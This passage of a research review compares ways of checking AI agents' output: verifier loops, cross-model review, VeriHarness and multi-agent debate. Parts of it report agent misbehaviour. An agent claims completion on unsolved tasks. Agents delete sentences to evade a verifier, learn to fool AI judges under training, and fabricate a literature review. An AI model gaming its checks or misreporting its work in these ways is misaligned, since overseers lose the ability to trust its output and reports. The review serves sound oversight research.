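Part of the contrast between people and models comes from their different starting accuracy. By the condition in the previous section, a more accurate judge has more right answers to lose. The debates led Sonnet to correct 5 of its 28 wrong answers (18%) and abandon 17 of its 162 right ones (10%), so its accuracy fell. People corrected 19 of 54 wrong answers (35%) and abandoned 4 of 38 right ones (11%). If Sonnet had started at the people's 41.3% and changed its answers at the same two rates, its accuracy would have risen by about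 6 points. But people were also about twice as likely as Sonnet to correct a wrong answer.

The researchers tried to remove this difference by prompting models to hold a right or wrong general belief, which brought overall starting accuracy close to 50%. Sonnet still did not improve overall. Its accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% with a right belief and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% with a wrong one. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained significantly, by 7 and 10 points. These results are hard to interpret because the prompt told each model both to answer from its assigned viewpoint and to revise that viewpoint if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A model that kept its wrong answer may just have been following the first instruction.

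## How a verifier catches errors and what it misses

The models that judged claims from memory gave one verdict per claim. In single-agent orchestration, the verifier works inside a loop, and the number of errors it stops depends on both the loop and the model.

### The loop and its stopping rule

As in the contract example, the verifier either accepts the agent's output or sends it back for revision with reasons. A stopping rule ends the cycle, usually at the first acceptance or after a fixed number of attempts. If the verifier hasn't accepted any output by then, a person takes over or the task counts as failed.

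An agent's claim to have finished is a poor stopping rule. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) reports on 1,750 attempts by four models at 50 tasks. One model submitted work every time, but an outside check found that it had solved the task in only 44% of its attempts. In the loop Jarmak describes, the agent never edits an output that already has a verdict. Each correction is a new candidate that needs its own check, so approval of one version of a contract summary, for example, can't carry over to the next.

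*Artificial Organisations* describes a working loop for writing documents in which one agent drafts, a second compares the draft with the sources, and a third judges the argument without seeing the sources. The system completed 69% of 474 tasks, and the completed tasks took an average of 4.3 rounds and cost an average of $0.29. The source checker judged that 52% of the drafts it reviewed were fabricated. Nobody compared those verdicts with known answers, so the figure may include false alarms, and the checker may have missed errors in the drafts it accepted. The system also wrote the paper, under its developer's direction.

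### Errors left after one check

Three rates determine how many errors remain among accepted outputs. Let e be the agent's error rate, r the verifier's recall and f its false alarm rate. The verifier accepts a share e(1 − r) of all outputs although they are wrong, and a share (1 − e)(1 − f) that are right. The share of accepted outputs that are wrong is therefore

e(1 − r) / [e(1 − r) + (1 − e)(1 − f)]

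In the earlier example of 100 outputs, e is 20%, r is 80% and f is 10%. The formula gives 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.72), or 5.3%, which matches the 4 wrong outputs among the 76 accepted.

Raising recall from 80% to 90% would cut the 5.3% to 2.7%. Removing every false alarm would lower it only to 4.8%, but would also save the agent a lot of needless revision. If recall equals the false alarm rate, the formula returns e, because the verifier rejects right and wrong outputs equally often.

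Suppose the agent tries again after each rejection, with the same 20% chance of error every time. However many times it retries, 5.3% of the accepted outputs are still wrong. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) use this limit to define "verifier gain", the share of accepted answers that are right minus the share that the agent gets right alone. In the example it is 94.7 − 80, or 14.7 points. They tested the measure on 144 pairs of models, letting one model retry up to ten times until the other accepted. The predicted gains tracked the measured ones, more closely with ten attempts than with three.

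### The same model looks again

The simplest check is to ask a model to review what it has just written, but its earlier reasoning is still in its context. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested whether a fresh session helps. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 30 pieces of code, technical tutorials and presentation scripts in Korean, each with five planted errors, and the same model reviewed them under four conditions. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) added models from two other developers as reviewers.

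| Reviewer | What it could see | Recall of planted errors | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, same session | The whole conversation | 28.3% | 26.2% |
| Opus 4.6, same session, second review | The conversation and its first review | 22.7% | 21.0% |
| Opus 4.6, fresh session | The request and the work | 21.8% | 27.4% |
| Opus 4.6, fresh session | The work only | 27.1% | 31.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | The work only | 39.8% | 27.5% |
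| Gemini 2.5 Pro | The work only | 29.3% | 29.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | The work only | 23.9% | 34.2% |

Even the best reviewer missed about three of the five errors in each piece. The precision figures are probably too low, because the experiment counted real defects that nobody had planted as false alarms. Every piece contained errors, so the experiment can't give a false alarm rate for correct work, and the formula above can't be applied to it. The program that matched findings to errors was unaudited and relied partly on Korean keywords, although some of the reviews were in English.

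A second review in the same session did significantly worse than a review in a fresh session. The second review produced about as many findings as the first, but fewer were correct. A developer who keeps asking "are you sure?" in one conversation is therefore probably collecting incorrect findings.

The evidence that a fresh session beats a single review in the same session is much weaker. Song first reported a significant advantage, then found that 92% of the findings in one same-session run appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files. Without that run, the difference is not significant. Song also cites Tsui's study of 14 open models not trained for step-by-step reasoning. These models often failed to correct errors in their own output that they could correct when the same errors came from outside, with an average "blind spot rate" of 64.5%, but Song's own data show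 no effect that large.

### A different model, or a better one

Lu and colleagues compared self-checking with checking by other models on a much larger scale, using 37 open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and nine benchmarks. The gain from verification was smallest when a model checked its own answers, larger when it checked another model from the same family, and usually largest when it checked a model from a different family. Models that were better at solving problems were also more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves and from models in the same family. Verifiers also accepted more wrong answers from models in other families when those models' solutions resembled their own.

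Newer models may gain little from a separate check of their own work because they already check it while solving the problem. Lu and colleagues found phrases such as "wait" and "let me check" in 96% of outputs from Qwen3 models and 73% from DeepSeek models, but in only 1% to 2% from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families.

Verification helped more with mathematics and logic puzzles than with factual questions. Checking a completed Sudoku for repeated digits is far easier than solving it, but checking a fact from memory takes the same knowledge as stating it.

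In Song's experiment, GPT-5.4 found the most errors, but Gemini 2.5 Flash found fewer than Opus did in its own work. GPT-5.4's lead over Opus in a fresh session was not statistically significant on F1. The experiment can't show whether GPT-5.4 found more errors because it differed from Opus or because it was a better reviewer. Every outside reviewer scored higher than Opus on the tutorials, while Opus in a fresh session scored highest on code.

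Reviewers were much better at finding false statements than omissions. Opus in a fresh session caught 48% of factual errors but only 19% of missing functions and 13% of failures to allow for the setting where the work would be used. When GPT-5.4 could see the original request, it caught 58%, 21% and 26% respectively. In the contract example, a reviewer would be more likely to notice the wrong notice period than a missing one.

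Outside reviewers also raised false alarms because of gaps in their own knowledge. By a keyword count, these made up about 9% of their false findings, and most were claims that features or tools specific to the generating model did not exist. A verifier older than the agent might keep rejecting correct work for this reason, and the agent might eventually remove that work.

More calls to one model can still help. In *Verdict*, Kalra and Tang (2025) ran three GPT-4o judges, checked each judgment with a second GPT-4o call, and combined the results. These six calls detected unfactual answers to experts' questions with 79.2% accuracy, compared with 64.7% for a single call to one GPT-4o judge. Kalra and Tang were testing their own software, and they report accuracy without separating misses from false alarms.

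### Fixed tests

A program that runs fixed tests gives the same verdict on the same code every time, however fluently someone explains the code. But it checks only what someone wrote tests for. Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik (2026) note in *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* that wrong code can pass every test in a fixed set. Their mathematical theory leaves this case out and assumes that completed checks are right. Tests can also reject correct work. The tests for one BigCodeBench task required nine dates, though the task's instructions implied ten.

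Jarmak distinguishes two ways such a check can fail. The test may be unable to tell acceptable work from unacceptable work, or it may not have run properly on the right version. Better tests fix only the first problem. Even a perfect program will miss any errors introduced since yesterday if it checks yesterday's contract summary and approves today's, so a verdict should name the exact file it refers to.

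### Errors that no checker sees

If one verifier misses 20% of errors, adding a second with the same miss rate cuts the misses to 4% (20% of 20%), provided the two miss errors independently. The reduction is smaller when they share a blind spot.

Suppose 10% of errors are invisible to every checker, and each checker misses one ninth of the rest. One check then misses

10% + 90% × 1/9 = 20%

and two checks both miss

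10% + 90% × 1/9 × 1/9 = 11.1%

A third check would lower the miss rate only to 10.1%, and further checks could never bring it below 10%. Each added check also raises the false alarm rate. If either of two verifiers can reject an output and their false alarms are independent, that rate rises from 10% to 19%. In the example of 100 outputs, two checks would accept about 65 correct outputs and 2.2 wrong ones, so 3.3% of accepted outputs would be wrong, compared with 1.2% if the verifiers' misses were independent.

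In Song's data, reviewers missed the same errors more often than independent reviewers would. In one pair of runs, Opus in a fresh session found 56 of the 150 planted errors and GPT-5.4 found 64. Both found 35 of the same errors, so together they found 85 and missed 65. If their misses had been independent, both would have missed about 54.

The same counts give a rough estimate of how many errors neither model can detect. Opus found 35 (55%) of the 64 errors that GPT-5.4 found. If Opus found 55% of all the errors that either model could detect, its 56 finds imply about 102 detectable errors, leaving 48 of the 150 that neither could detect. Ecologists use a similar method to estimate animal populations, marking some animals and counting how many they catch again. The estimate of 48 is probably too high, because errors vary in difficulty and more reviews would find some of the harder ones.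 That distinction makes no practical difference to someone relying on only two reviews.

A mixed pair of reviewers did better than two copies of the weaker one. One Opus review plus one GPT-5.4 review found 57% of the 145 errors, compared with 43% for two Opus reviews. But the mixed pair found only 82 errors to the 76 found by two GPT-5.4 reviews, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The 57% was also the best result among several possible pairings of runs, which found between 45% and 57%.

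Stronger models may have more errors in common. Song cites a 2025 study by Kim and colleagues, which found that when two models on one leaderboard both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Two models picking at random among three wrong options would agree a third of the time. The overlap was greater for larger and more accurate models. A developer who replaces both the agent and the verifier with better models may therefore see fewer errors in total, but the verifier may catch a smaller share of them.

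### VeriHarness: ten runs and an investigating verifier

In *VeriHarness*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) tried to make a verifier more effective when it is the same model as the agent. Their system is the closest in the recent literature to the investigating magistrate discussed earlier, because it can open source files, run code and recompute figures. It cannot see reference answers or grading criteria.

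The agent first attempts each task ten times. Two instances of the model then review the outputs separately. The disagreement resolver looks for places where the outputs differ and checks the competing versions against the files. The consensus challenger looks for mistakes that all ten share, including requirements they all missed. A third instance then reads both sets of findings, picks the best output and revises it.

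In the paper's example, the task is to report a company's revenue for 2025. Two outputs give 100 million from a draft report, one gives 120 million from the final report, and all three label the amount as dollars. The resolver finds that the final report replaced the draft, so the correct figure is 120 million, although a majority vote would have chosen 100 million. The challenger reads the source file and finds that the currency is the euro, an error that comparing the outputs could not have exposed because they all had it.

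Zhang and colleagues tested the system with Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8 on five benchmarks of long office and coding tasks. The scores measure the quality of the final output on each benchmark's own scale, so they do not show how many errors the verifier caught.

| Benchmark | Type of work | Flash, one run | Flash with VeriHarness | Opus, one run | Opus with VeriHarness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
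| APEX-Agents | Banking, law, consulting | 48.1 | 54.8 | 35.8 | 47.5 |
| Workspace-Bench Lite | Tasks across many files | 56.5 | 65.4 | 60.5 | 67.3 |
| WorkBuddy Bench | Code, office, web | 73.2 | 78.2 | 79.0 | 83.7 |
| SpreadsheetBench 2 | Business spreadsheets | 27.3 | 32.2 | 30.1 | 34.3 |
| JobBench | 35 white-collar occupations | 30.9 | 36.2 | 42.8 | 47.6 |
| Average | | 47.2 | 53.4 | 49.6 | 56.1 |

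The gains over a single run averaged 6.2 points for Flash and 6.4 for Opus. About two thirds of the gain came from picking a better output and the rest from revising it. Majority voting over the same ten outputs gained less than one point with either model.

Access to the files alone was not enough. When the researchers gave a verifier the same tools but only a simple instruction to score the outputs, it achieved about half of VeriHarness's gain from selection. The full system also has written "skills", short guides to common mistakes in a certain kind of document, such as a growth rate calculated over different years than its label states. Without them, the average for Opus fell from 56.1 to 53.8.

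Always choosing the best of the ten outputs would have given a score of about 63 with either model. VeriHarness therefore achieved less than a third of the improvement possible through selection.

Selecting an output cost $1.44 per task with Flash and $3.92 with Opus, and applying the revisions cost about three times as much. These figures depend on a discount for text the model has already processed. Without it, selection would have cost $5.40 and $13.06. They also exclude the cost of the ten runs. Zhang and colleagues spent over $100,000 on about 26,000 runs, or roughly $4 each, so ten runs cost about $40 per task on average. The voting and judging methods in their comparison used the same ten runs, but a single run cost far less, and the average gain of six points has to justify the extra cost.

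### Why the shared errors survived

Opus's work on APEX-Agents contained 1,692 separate claims. All ten outputs agreed on 917 of them, and 34% of those agreed values were wrong. All ten runs therefore made the same mistake on about 18% of all claims. If the runs had been independent and each had been wrong half the time, all ten would have been wrong on only about one claim in a thousand.

Disagreement between outputs was a more useful signal. For 74% of the disputed claims, at least one output had a correct version, but the most common version was correct only 47% of the time. Selection scored 6.1 points above the average output when the ten outputs gave different answers, but only 0.6 points above it when they gave the same answer.

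The challenger was meant to catch errors that all ten outputs shared. It never refuted a claim that all ten had right, but it missed many shared errors. In about 70% of these misses, it had checked a correct intermediate result, while the mistake was in a later step. For example, it might have confirmed a sum from the source data but missed that the agent then used the sum wrongly. Zhang and colleagues write that the verifier tends to stop where the agent's runs stopped.

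More computation of the same kind probably would not fix this, because the verifier needs guidance on where else to look. In a further experiment, the model rewrote its skills using the graders' comments on practice tasks. Revising the human-written skills this way added 6.8 points on new APEX-Agents tasks and 3.7 on new spreadsheet tasks. On both benchmarks, the model learned not to treat a recalculation as confirmation just because it matched the ten outputs. The graders behind that lesson had the right answers, so the method needs labeled examples, even though the finished verifier doesn't.

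### Retrying until the verifier says yes

The formula for remaining errors assumed that the agent has the same chance of error on every attempt. But some tasks are harder than others, and then retries can let wrong answers through on many of the tasks where the verifier first caught an error. Suppose the agent always gets 80 of 100 tasks right and the other 20 wrong. The verifier still catches 80% of wrong outputs and rejects 10% of right ones, and it may miss the error each time the agent rewrites a wrong answer.

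With one attempt per task, 5.3% of accepted outputs are wrong, as before. The share rises to 10.9% with up to three attempts and 18.2% with up to ten, because each retry gives the verifier another chance to accept a wrong answer, even though the verifier itself is no worse.

Outputs that needed several attempts deserve more suspicion. Under the same assumptions, 31% of outputs accepted on the second attempt are wrong, as are 78% of those accepted on the third. Real agents correct some of their mistakes after reading the verifier's reasons, so the true figures should be lower. Even so, a developer could easily record the number of attempts and send outputs accepted late to a person for review.

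An agent can also use the verifier's reasons to avoid the objection without fixing the error. If the verifier reports that "30 days" does not match clause 9, the agent could correct the number or delete the sentence. A verifier that only compares the figures in the summary with the contract would accept either change.

### Training against a fallible verifier

Training strengthens this effect because it changes what the agent tends to produce. In the earlier example, 80 of 100 outputs are right and 20 are wrong. The verifier never catches one type of error, which accounts for 2 of the wrong outputs. It misses one ninth of the other 18 and rejects 10% of the right outputs. In each round, the developer keeps the accepted outputs and trains the agent to produce more like them. If the agent then produces each type in proportion to how often the verifier accepted it, and learns nothing else, the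 results are as follows.

| Rounds of training | Right | Wrong, visible to the verifier | Wrong, invisible to it | Accepted by the verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.0% | 18.0% | 2.0% | 76.0% |
| 1 | 94.7% | 2.6% | 2.6% | 88.2% |
| 2 | 96.7% | 0.3% | 3.0% | 90.0% |
| 10 | 93.3% | 0.0% | 6.7% | 90.7% |
| 20 | 82.9% | 0.0% | 17.1% | 91.7% |
| 30 | 62.9% | 0.0% | 37.1% | 93.7% |

The first two rounds make the agent much better. After that, its quality falls while the acceptance rate the developer sees keeps rising. Jarmak illustrates the same pattern with a sketch in which a measured score keeps rising after real quality has peaked.

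False alarms drive the decline in this example. The verifier rejects a tenth of the right outputs but none of the invisible errors, so every round increases those errors relative to right outputs. With no false alarms, the share of wrong outputs would settle at 2.4%. A modest false alarm rate does damage when the verdicts are used for training, though it may look harmless when the verifier only checks finished work, since the agent can try again.

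The calculation leaves out any new tricks the agent might discover, which would make matters worse. Brown-Cohen and Kenton observe that models trained on an AI judge's rewards learn to fool it, which suggests that agents do discover such tricks. To notice this, a developer needs a check that isn't used in training, such as a regular sample of accepted outputs that people compare with the sources.

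An agent under pressure from a verifier doesn't always try to get around it. *Artificial Organisations* describes a system that was asked for a literature review but given only raw search transcripts, so it could not complete the task honestly. The drafting agent first tried to fabricate the review. After five rounds of rejection, it had moved towards refusing the task and proposing alternatives, without being instructed to. This is a single case, and the loop involved no training. The verifier could also check every claim against the sources, so few fabrications would probably have passed.

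## Debate and single-agent methods at equal cost

Calling a model repeatedly can raise accuracy even if agents never exchange messages, so comparing debate with a single answer can overstate the benefit of debate. Only a comparison that gives both methods the same amount of compute can show how much the exchange itself improves accuracy.

### Why a single answer is a weak baseline

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi illustrates the problem with results from Choi and colleagues (2025), averaged over 14 model-benchmark pairs. A single answer was right 67.0% of the time and five debating agents 71.5%, an apparent gain of 4.5 points. But a majority vote over the same five agents' first answers, given before they read each other's, was right 74.7% of the time. Sampling five answers and taking a vote had added 7.7 points, and the debate then lowered accuracy by 3.2 points.

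*The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B on a set of math problems with unusually large numbers. One copy of the model, answering once in at most four lines, solved 25.6% of them. Ten copies that debated for three rounds solved 58.8%. Ten copies that each revised their own answer without seeing anyone else's, and then voted, solved 61.0% with less than a third of the tokens used in the debate. Agents did best, at 63.2%, when the messages they received were about unrelated problems. Bertalanič and Fortuna suggest that the agents may have picked up useful arithmetic or formatting from those messages, but they should have been able to do the same from relevant arguments.

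Counting calls understates the cost of a debate, because agents also have to read each other's messages. Suppose K agents debate for T rounds and read only the previous round's messages. Let r be the share of a single answer's tokens that the model writes, as opposed to the prompt it reads. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi calculates that the debate costs as many tokens as this number of independent answers:

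K × T + (T − 1) × K × (K − 1) × r

A debate with three agents and three rounds costs as much as 9 + 12r independent answers. If prompts and replies are equally long, r is 0.5 and the debate costs as much as 15 answers. If the agents reread every message from all earlier rounds, this rises to 22 or 23.

An experiment can't equalize thinking tokens, total tokens, money, time, samples and tool calls all at once, because they rarely rise together. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi therefore proposes that a study can show debate helps only if debate beats a baseline that uses at least as many resources, and can show debate adds nothing if a baseline that uses no more resources does as well. Under this rule, beating a single answer never shows that debate helps, because a single answer uses fewer resources.

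The same paper audits nine published studies of multi-agent systems, not all of which use debate. In 123 comparisons the multi-agent system beat a single answer, but in 53 of these it no longer did so when the baseline could draw several samples. The multi-agent systems scored 4.2 points lower on average than sampled or budget-matched baselines, and their average was lower in all eight studies that had such a baseline.

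### Debate against voting and self-correction

In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026) tested 23 open models, most of them small, on 100 questions per task. Three copies of a model debated for three rounds, and the control was a majority vote over nine independent answers from the same model. The table shows the average percentage of correct answers.

| Task | One answer | Debate | Vote over nine answers |
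|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2 | 91.5 | 90.6 |
| Grade-school math | 87.9 | 91.2 | 91.0 |
| General knowledge | 69.9 | 76.5 | 76.8 |
| Common sense | 72.6 | 78.3 | 80.6 |

Debate beat a single answer by 3 to 7 points on three tasks, and there was little room for improvement on arithmetic. But debate was statistically tied with a vote over nine answers on three tasks, and it did worse than the vote on the common-sense task.

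This comparison favored debate because it matched the number of generated answers, not the total tokens. The debates used 3.4 times as many tokens as the votes, mostly for rereading transcripts. With the same number of tokens, voting could have used about 30 independent answers. The difference in price is smaller, since providers usually charge less for text a model reads than for text it writes. When Sajjadi Mohammadabadi matched total tokens on a set of hard general knowledge questions, debate scored 1.5 points below voting.

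Another task is closer to checking written work. The models wrote biographies of 40 computer scientists, and judge models compared each claim with a reference article. Of the claims the judges could verify, 54.6% were right without debate and only 55.6% with it, compared with 64.6% for the independent samples.

Ferreira and colleagues also report some results in debate's favor. Agents corrected more answers than they spoiled, so their discussions raised accuracy. Teams of different models overturned 63.7% of wrong initial majorities, compared with 42.9% for teams of one model. Most of the change came in the first exchange, which raised the accuracy of ten mixed teams from 84.6% to 87.2%, and further rounds added nothing. But voting among nine independent answers from the same mix of models was slightly more accurate than debate, averaging 89.4% over 80 mixed teams compared with 88.4%.

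A technical fault may explain some of debate's poor record. In the first runs, long transcripts exceeded the models' context windows without triggering an error message. Debate trailed voting by 1.8 points in those runs and matched it once the fault was corrected. Other experiments with long transcripts may have the same fault, and readers could not detect it from a published average.

The overflow can't explain the results of Bertalanič and Fortuna, who cut each message to about 140 tokens. On difficult science, logic and accounting questions, ten debating copies of Qwen2.5-7B scored 60.7% and used 17,401 tokens per question. Ten copies that revised their answers in isolation scored 66.7% and used 6,170. A single agent given ten times the usual output allowance and told to check its own work beat the debate by 6 points, using a fraction of the tokens.

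Across three small models and two benchmarks, debate scored lower than isolated revision every time, by 1.7 to 27.6 points. The two differences for Llama 3.1 8B could be due to chance. The largest difference, for Ministral on math, is also doubtful because that model tended to hit its output limit mid-answer when it had to discuss other agents' reasoning.

The Qwen debates also ended with more agreement than isolated revision did (90.1% compared with 81.7%), but fewer of the final answers were right. At least one debater had the right answer at the end in 74.3% of cases, but the vote discarded it in about one case in seven. A verifier that could recognize right answers could have recovered these. Isolated revision differs from the verifier design, however, because each agent reviews its own work.

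### Debate against one agent that thinks for longer

A developer can also use the budget for a longer chain of reasoning. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Dat Tran and Douwe Kiela of Stanford University tested a single agent and several kinds of team on questions that require combining several facts. The single agent and each team had the same limit on thinking tokens, the text a model writes to reason before it answers. In the debate version, two debaters split the budget, answered independently and criticized each other's answers, and another model call chose the final answer. These are average percentages over two sets of questions and four models: Qwen3 30B, a 70B DeepSeek-R1 model, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

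| Thinking tokens allowed | One agent | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0 | 37.0 |
| 500 | 39.0 | 38.0 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 38.8 |
| 2,000 | 42.1 | 40.3 |
| 5,000 | 42.7 | 42.0 |
| 10,000 | 42.6 | 42.0 |

Debate clearly beat the single agent only when thinking was limited to 100 tokens, which is too few for any useful reasoning. It may have led there because the limit covers only thinking, so debaters could still reason in the critiques they sent each other. At higher limits, the single agent was slightly ahead on average.

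Agents could use fewer tokens than the limit allowed. With a limit of 1,000, a single Gemini 2.5 Flash agent wrote fewer than 300 on average, about half as many as a team working in sequence. This makes the result stronger, because the single agent did at least as well with fewer tokens.

Debate scored higher than the single agent when the strongest model answered the harder questions. With a limit of 5,000 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 47.0% in debate and 41.9% alone. Asking the single agent to list ambiguities and weigh interpretations before answering raised its score to 45.5%, so much of debate's lead probably came from the single agent stopping too early. Tran and Kiela still count the single agent as best or statistically tied at every limit above 100 tokens.

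### What messages between agents can add

Tran and Kiela also offer a theoretical reason to expect this. Let Y be the right answer, C everything a single agent can read, and M the messages that a team derives from C. A standard theorem, the data processing inequality, states that

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. Summarizing or discussing a text cannot put more information about the answer into it. An agent with the full text could always write the same messages itself and then decide as the team would, so its lowest possible error rate is never higher than the team's.

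This holds only for an agent that makes perfect use of what it reads, and no real model does. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves a related result for debate. If all agents receive the same material, their transcript contains no new information about the answer, although writing it may still help a limited model think. The proof assumes that no outside information arrives, such as a program's test result or a document that a verifier or debater looks up.

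Debate could also add information when each agent holds different evidence. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested this with questions that agents could answer only by pooling their clues. Debate did better than a smaller pool of independent answers, but worse than a control in which agents read messages about a different question, and worse than guessing among the four options. The agents had useful information to exchange but failed to use it, which fits the earlier finding that at least one agent usually left out a clue that only it had.

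A single agent can also lose its advantage when its input is corrupted. Tran and Kiela corrupted the text given to Qwen3 30B and compared one agent with a sequential team. In the team, a planner splits the question into steps, workers solve them in order, and a final call combines the results. Both had 1,000 thinking tokens. The single agent was ahead when random words replaced 30% of the text. The two were closer at 50%, and the team was clearly better at 70%. Blanking out words gave a similar but weaker pattern. Deleting words or adding irrelevant sentences never gave the team a clear lead.

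The corrupted-input test is therefore evidence for dividing up the work when a text is garbled, such as a badly scanned contract. It provides little evidence about debate, because the team members passed on results without arguing about them.

### Two results in debate's favor

*L-MAD* reports gains of up to 8% over single-agent methods in legal reasoning. Its task is to decide whether a statement follows from given articles of the Civil Code, which is similar to checking one sentence of a contract summary against the contract. By default, three agents with different expert personas discuss the question neutrally, without the attorneys and presiding judge described earlier. They either continue until they agree or vote after a fixed number of rounds. The table gives average accuracy over three years of questions, 264 in total.

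| Model | One answer | Vote over three answers | Debate until agreement | Debate, then vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 30B-A3B | 80.9 | 80.7 | 88.5 | 84.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 81.6 | 83.0 | 87.2 | 89.4 |
| Qwen3 32B | 89.2 | 90.0 | 88.6 | 85.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.9 | 73.1 | 64.5 | 68.5 |

Debate helped two of the models by a wide margin, did nothing for the best one and harmed the weakest. The budgets were far from equal, since three agents debating for three rounds make at least nine calls and the voting baseline made three. The baseline was also weak because the researchers set the randomness of the replies very low, so its three answers were probably almost identical and voting over them could add little. For Qwen3 30B-A3B, voting scored no better than a single answer.

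Showing Qwen3 30B-A3B six worked examples was a better single-agent method and reached 83.5% accuracy. Debate beat the best single-agent result by about 5 points for that model and 6 for Qwen3 8B. Those gains are still large, and there is no evidence in the data that more samples would have closed the gap. But one answer from Qwen3 32B was about as accurate as the best debate among smaller models. In further tests with Qwen3 8B, adding agents raised accuracy a little and adding rounds lowered it.

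The other favorable result measures error detection directly. In July 2025, Scale, which sells training data for AI models, reported that debate raised the share of wrong expert-level answers its system caught from 23% to 82%. Two models first solve each problem themselves. If they disagree with each other or with the proposed answer, they debate, and a third model gives the verdict. Scale compared this with a single call to one model at its maximum reasoning budget, to bring the costs as close together as possible.

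The gain was up to 35 points when the company used Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 as debaters and OpenAI's o3 as judge. The jump from 23% to 82% is 59 points, so it must come from the other setup, in which two open models debated and a small model with 8 billion parameters judged. Adding a judge changed the comparison in both setups. With o3, the debate used a strong model that the baselines lacked. The 8B judge probably added less skill, but it could still compare two worked solutions.

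Pooling two verdicts can't explain the whole gain, because two models that each catch 23% of errors catch at most 46% between them. Solving the problem independently might explain much of the rest, since a checker with its own answer can compare the proposed answer with it. Scale did not report a control in which models solved the problem and voted without debating, so the effect of the arguments is unknown.

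Debate also raised the share of correct answers wrongly flagged as errors by an average of 29 percentage points. Half of the answers in Scale's test sets were wrong, which makes this tradeoff look good, but Scale reports that its final human reviewer had been flagging 9% of items in production. If 9% of 1,000 items were wrong, the 59-point gain in recall would catch about 53 more of the 90 errors, and the 29-point rise in false alarms would flag about 264 more of the 910 correct answers, or about five extra false alarms for each extra error caught. Scale considers this worthwhile, and it may be for a company that sells expensive expert data.

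The company produced these figures itself and gives no margins of error or underlying counts. It also reports that adding debate before the final review cut the share of items flagged in that review from 9% to 1%. This is encouraging, but a before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of debate from the effects of other changes in the process.

### How errors spread with and without a coordinator

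Most of these tests end in a short answer. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, by researchers at Google and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, covers longer work such as financial analysis, web research and software repair. It compares a single agent with several kinds of team across 260 combinations of model, task and design. In one kind, agents work separately and a final step joins their outputs without comparing them. In another, agents debate as peers. In a third, a coordinator assigns the work and checks the results before combining them.

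| | One agent | Separate agents | Peer debate | Central coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 46.6% | 37.0% | 47.7% | 46.3% |
| Reasoning turns per task | 7.2 | 11.4 | 26.1 | 27.7 |
| Error amplification | 1.0 | 17.2 | 7.8 | 4.4 |
| Logical contradictions | 12.3–18.7% | 16.8% | 11.5% | 9.1% |
| Numerical errors that build up | 20.9–24.1% | 23.2% | 18.3% | 18.3% |
| Omitted context | 15.8–25.2% | 24.1% | 11.2% | 8.3% |

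The amplification row gives estimates of how much extra work agents do because their coordination fails, so 17.2 does not mean 17 times as many wrong results. The paper estimates that the rate of failed tasks rises by a factor of only about 1.1 to 1.3. The average completion rates imply a factor of 1.18 for separate agents and almost exactly 1 for the other two teams. Separate agents also look especially bad because the final step was not allowed to take a vote.

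The results by error type are more useful for choosing a check. The coordinator left fewer contradictions and omissions than peer debate, perhaps because one agent saw all the parts together. Neither had an advantage on numerical errors. But debate was about one point ahead on completed tasks, and amplification did not significantly predict success once the researchers accounted for other measures.

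The type of task mattered far more than the type of team. On financial analysis, which splits easily into parts, the coordinator raised the success rate from 34.9% to 63.1%, and debate raised it to 60.9%. On planning tasks where each step depends on the last, a single agent succeeded 56.8% of the time, debate 33.2% and the coordinator 28.2%.

The Google and MIT researchers write that they matched total reasoning tokens, but they also report that the single agent had about three times as many successes per thousand tokens as debate, at nearly the same success rate. Those results don't fit equal token use, which may have been less equal than intended. The coordinator isn't a neutral verifier, because it plans and assigns the work it later checks.

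### Many attempts and a perfect check

If a reliable check already exists, a developer may do better to spend the budget on more attempts. In *When Independent Sampling Outperforms Agentic Reasoning*, Dong and Shigida (2026) compared repeated independent solutions with one agent that could run and debug its code. They used 216 programming problems from the contest site Codeforces and spent up to $2 per problem. The independent attempts solved more problems for the same money, and also for the same number of model calls.

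They derive a simple measure for such choices. If an attempt costs c dollars and succeeds with probability p, the best method for a large budget has the highest value of

−ln(1 − p) / c

Suppose one call costs $0.05 and succeeds 20% of the time, and an agent run costs $0.50 and succeeds 50% of the time. Dividing −ln(1 − success rate) by cost in dollars gives about 4.5 for the call and 1.4 for the agent run, so the call is the better value. Ten calls cost as much as one agent run, and if the attempts are independent, at least one of the ten succeeds 89% of the time.

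These results depend on the contest site's judge, which identifies the correct attempts. The verifier from the earlier example is less accurate, catching 80% of wrong outputs and rejecting 10% of right ones. If only 20% of attempts are right and the developer keeps the first one that verifier accepts, 47% of the accepted answers are wrong. The experiment matched the methods on dollars and model calls, but it allowed the independent method many more submissions to the judge because each agent run produced only one solution.

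### What each comparison measured

| Measured | Baseline | Study | Matched budget | Debate compared with the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer accuracy | One answer | Ferreira and colleagues | No | 3 to 7 points higher on three tasks, level on one |
| Answer accuracy | One agent thinking longer | Tran and Kiela | Thinking tokens | About 1 to 3 points lower above 100 tokens |
| Answer accuracy | Self-correction without exchange | Bertalanič and Fortuna | No, debate used 2 to 3 times the tokens | 2 to 28 points lower |
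| Answer accuracy | Voting | Ferreira and colleagues | Number of answers | Level on three tasks, 2 points lower on one |
| Answer accuracy | Voting | Sajjadi Mohammadabadi | Total tokens | 1.5 points lower |
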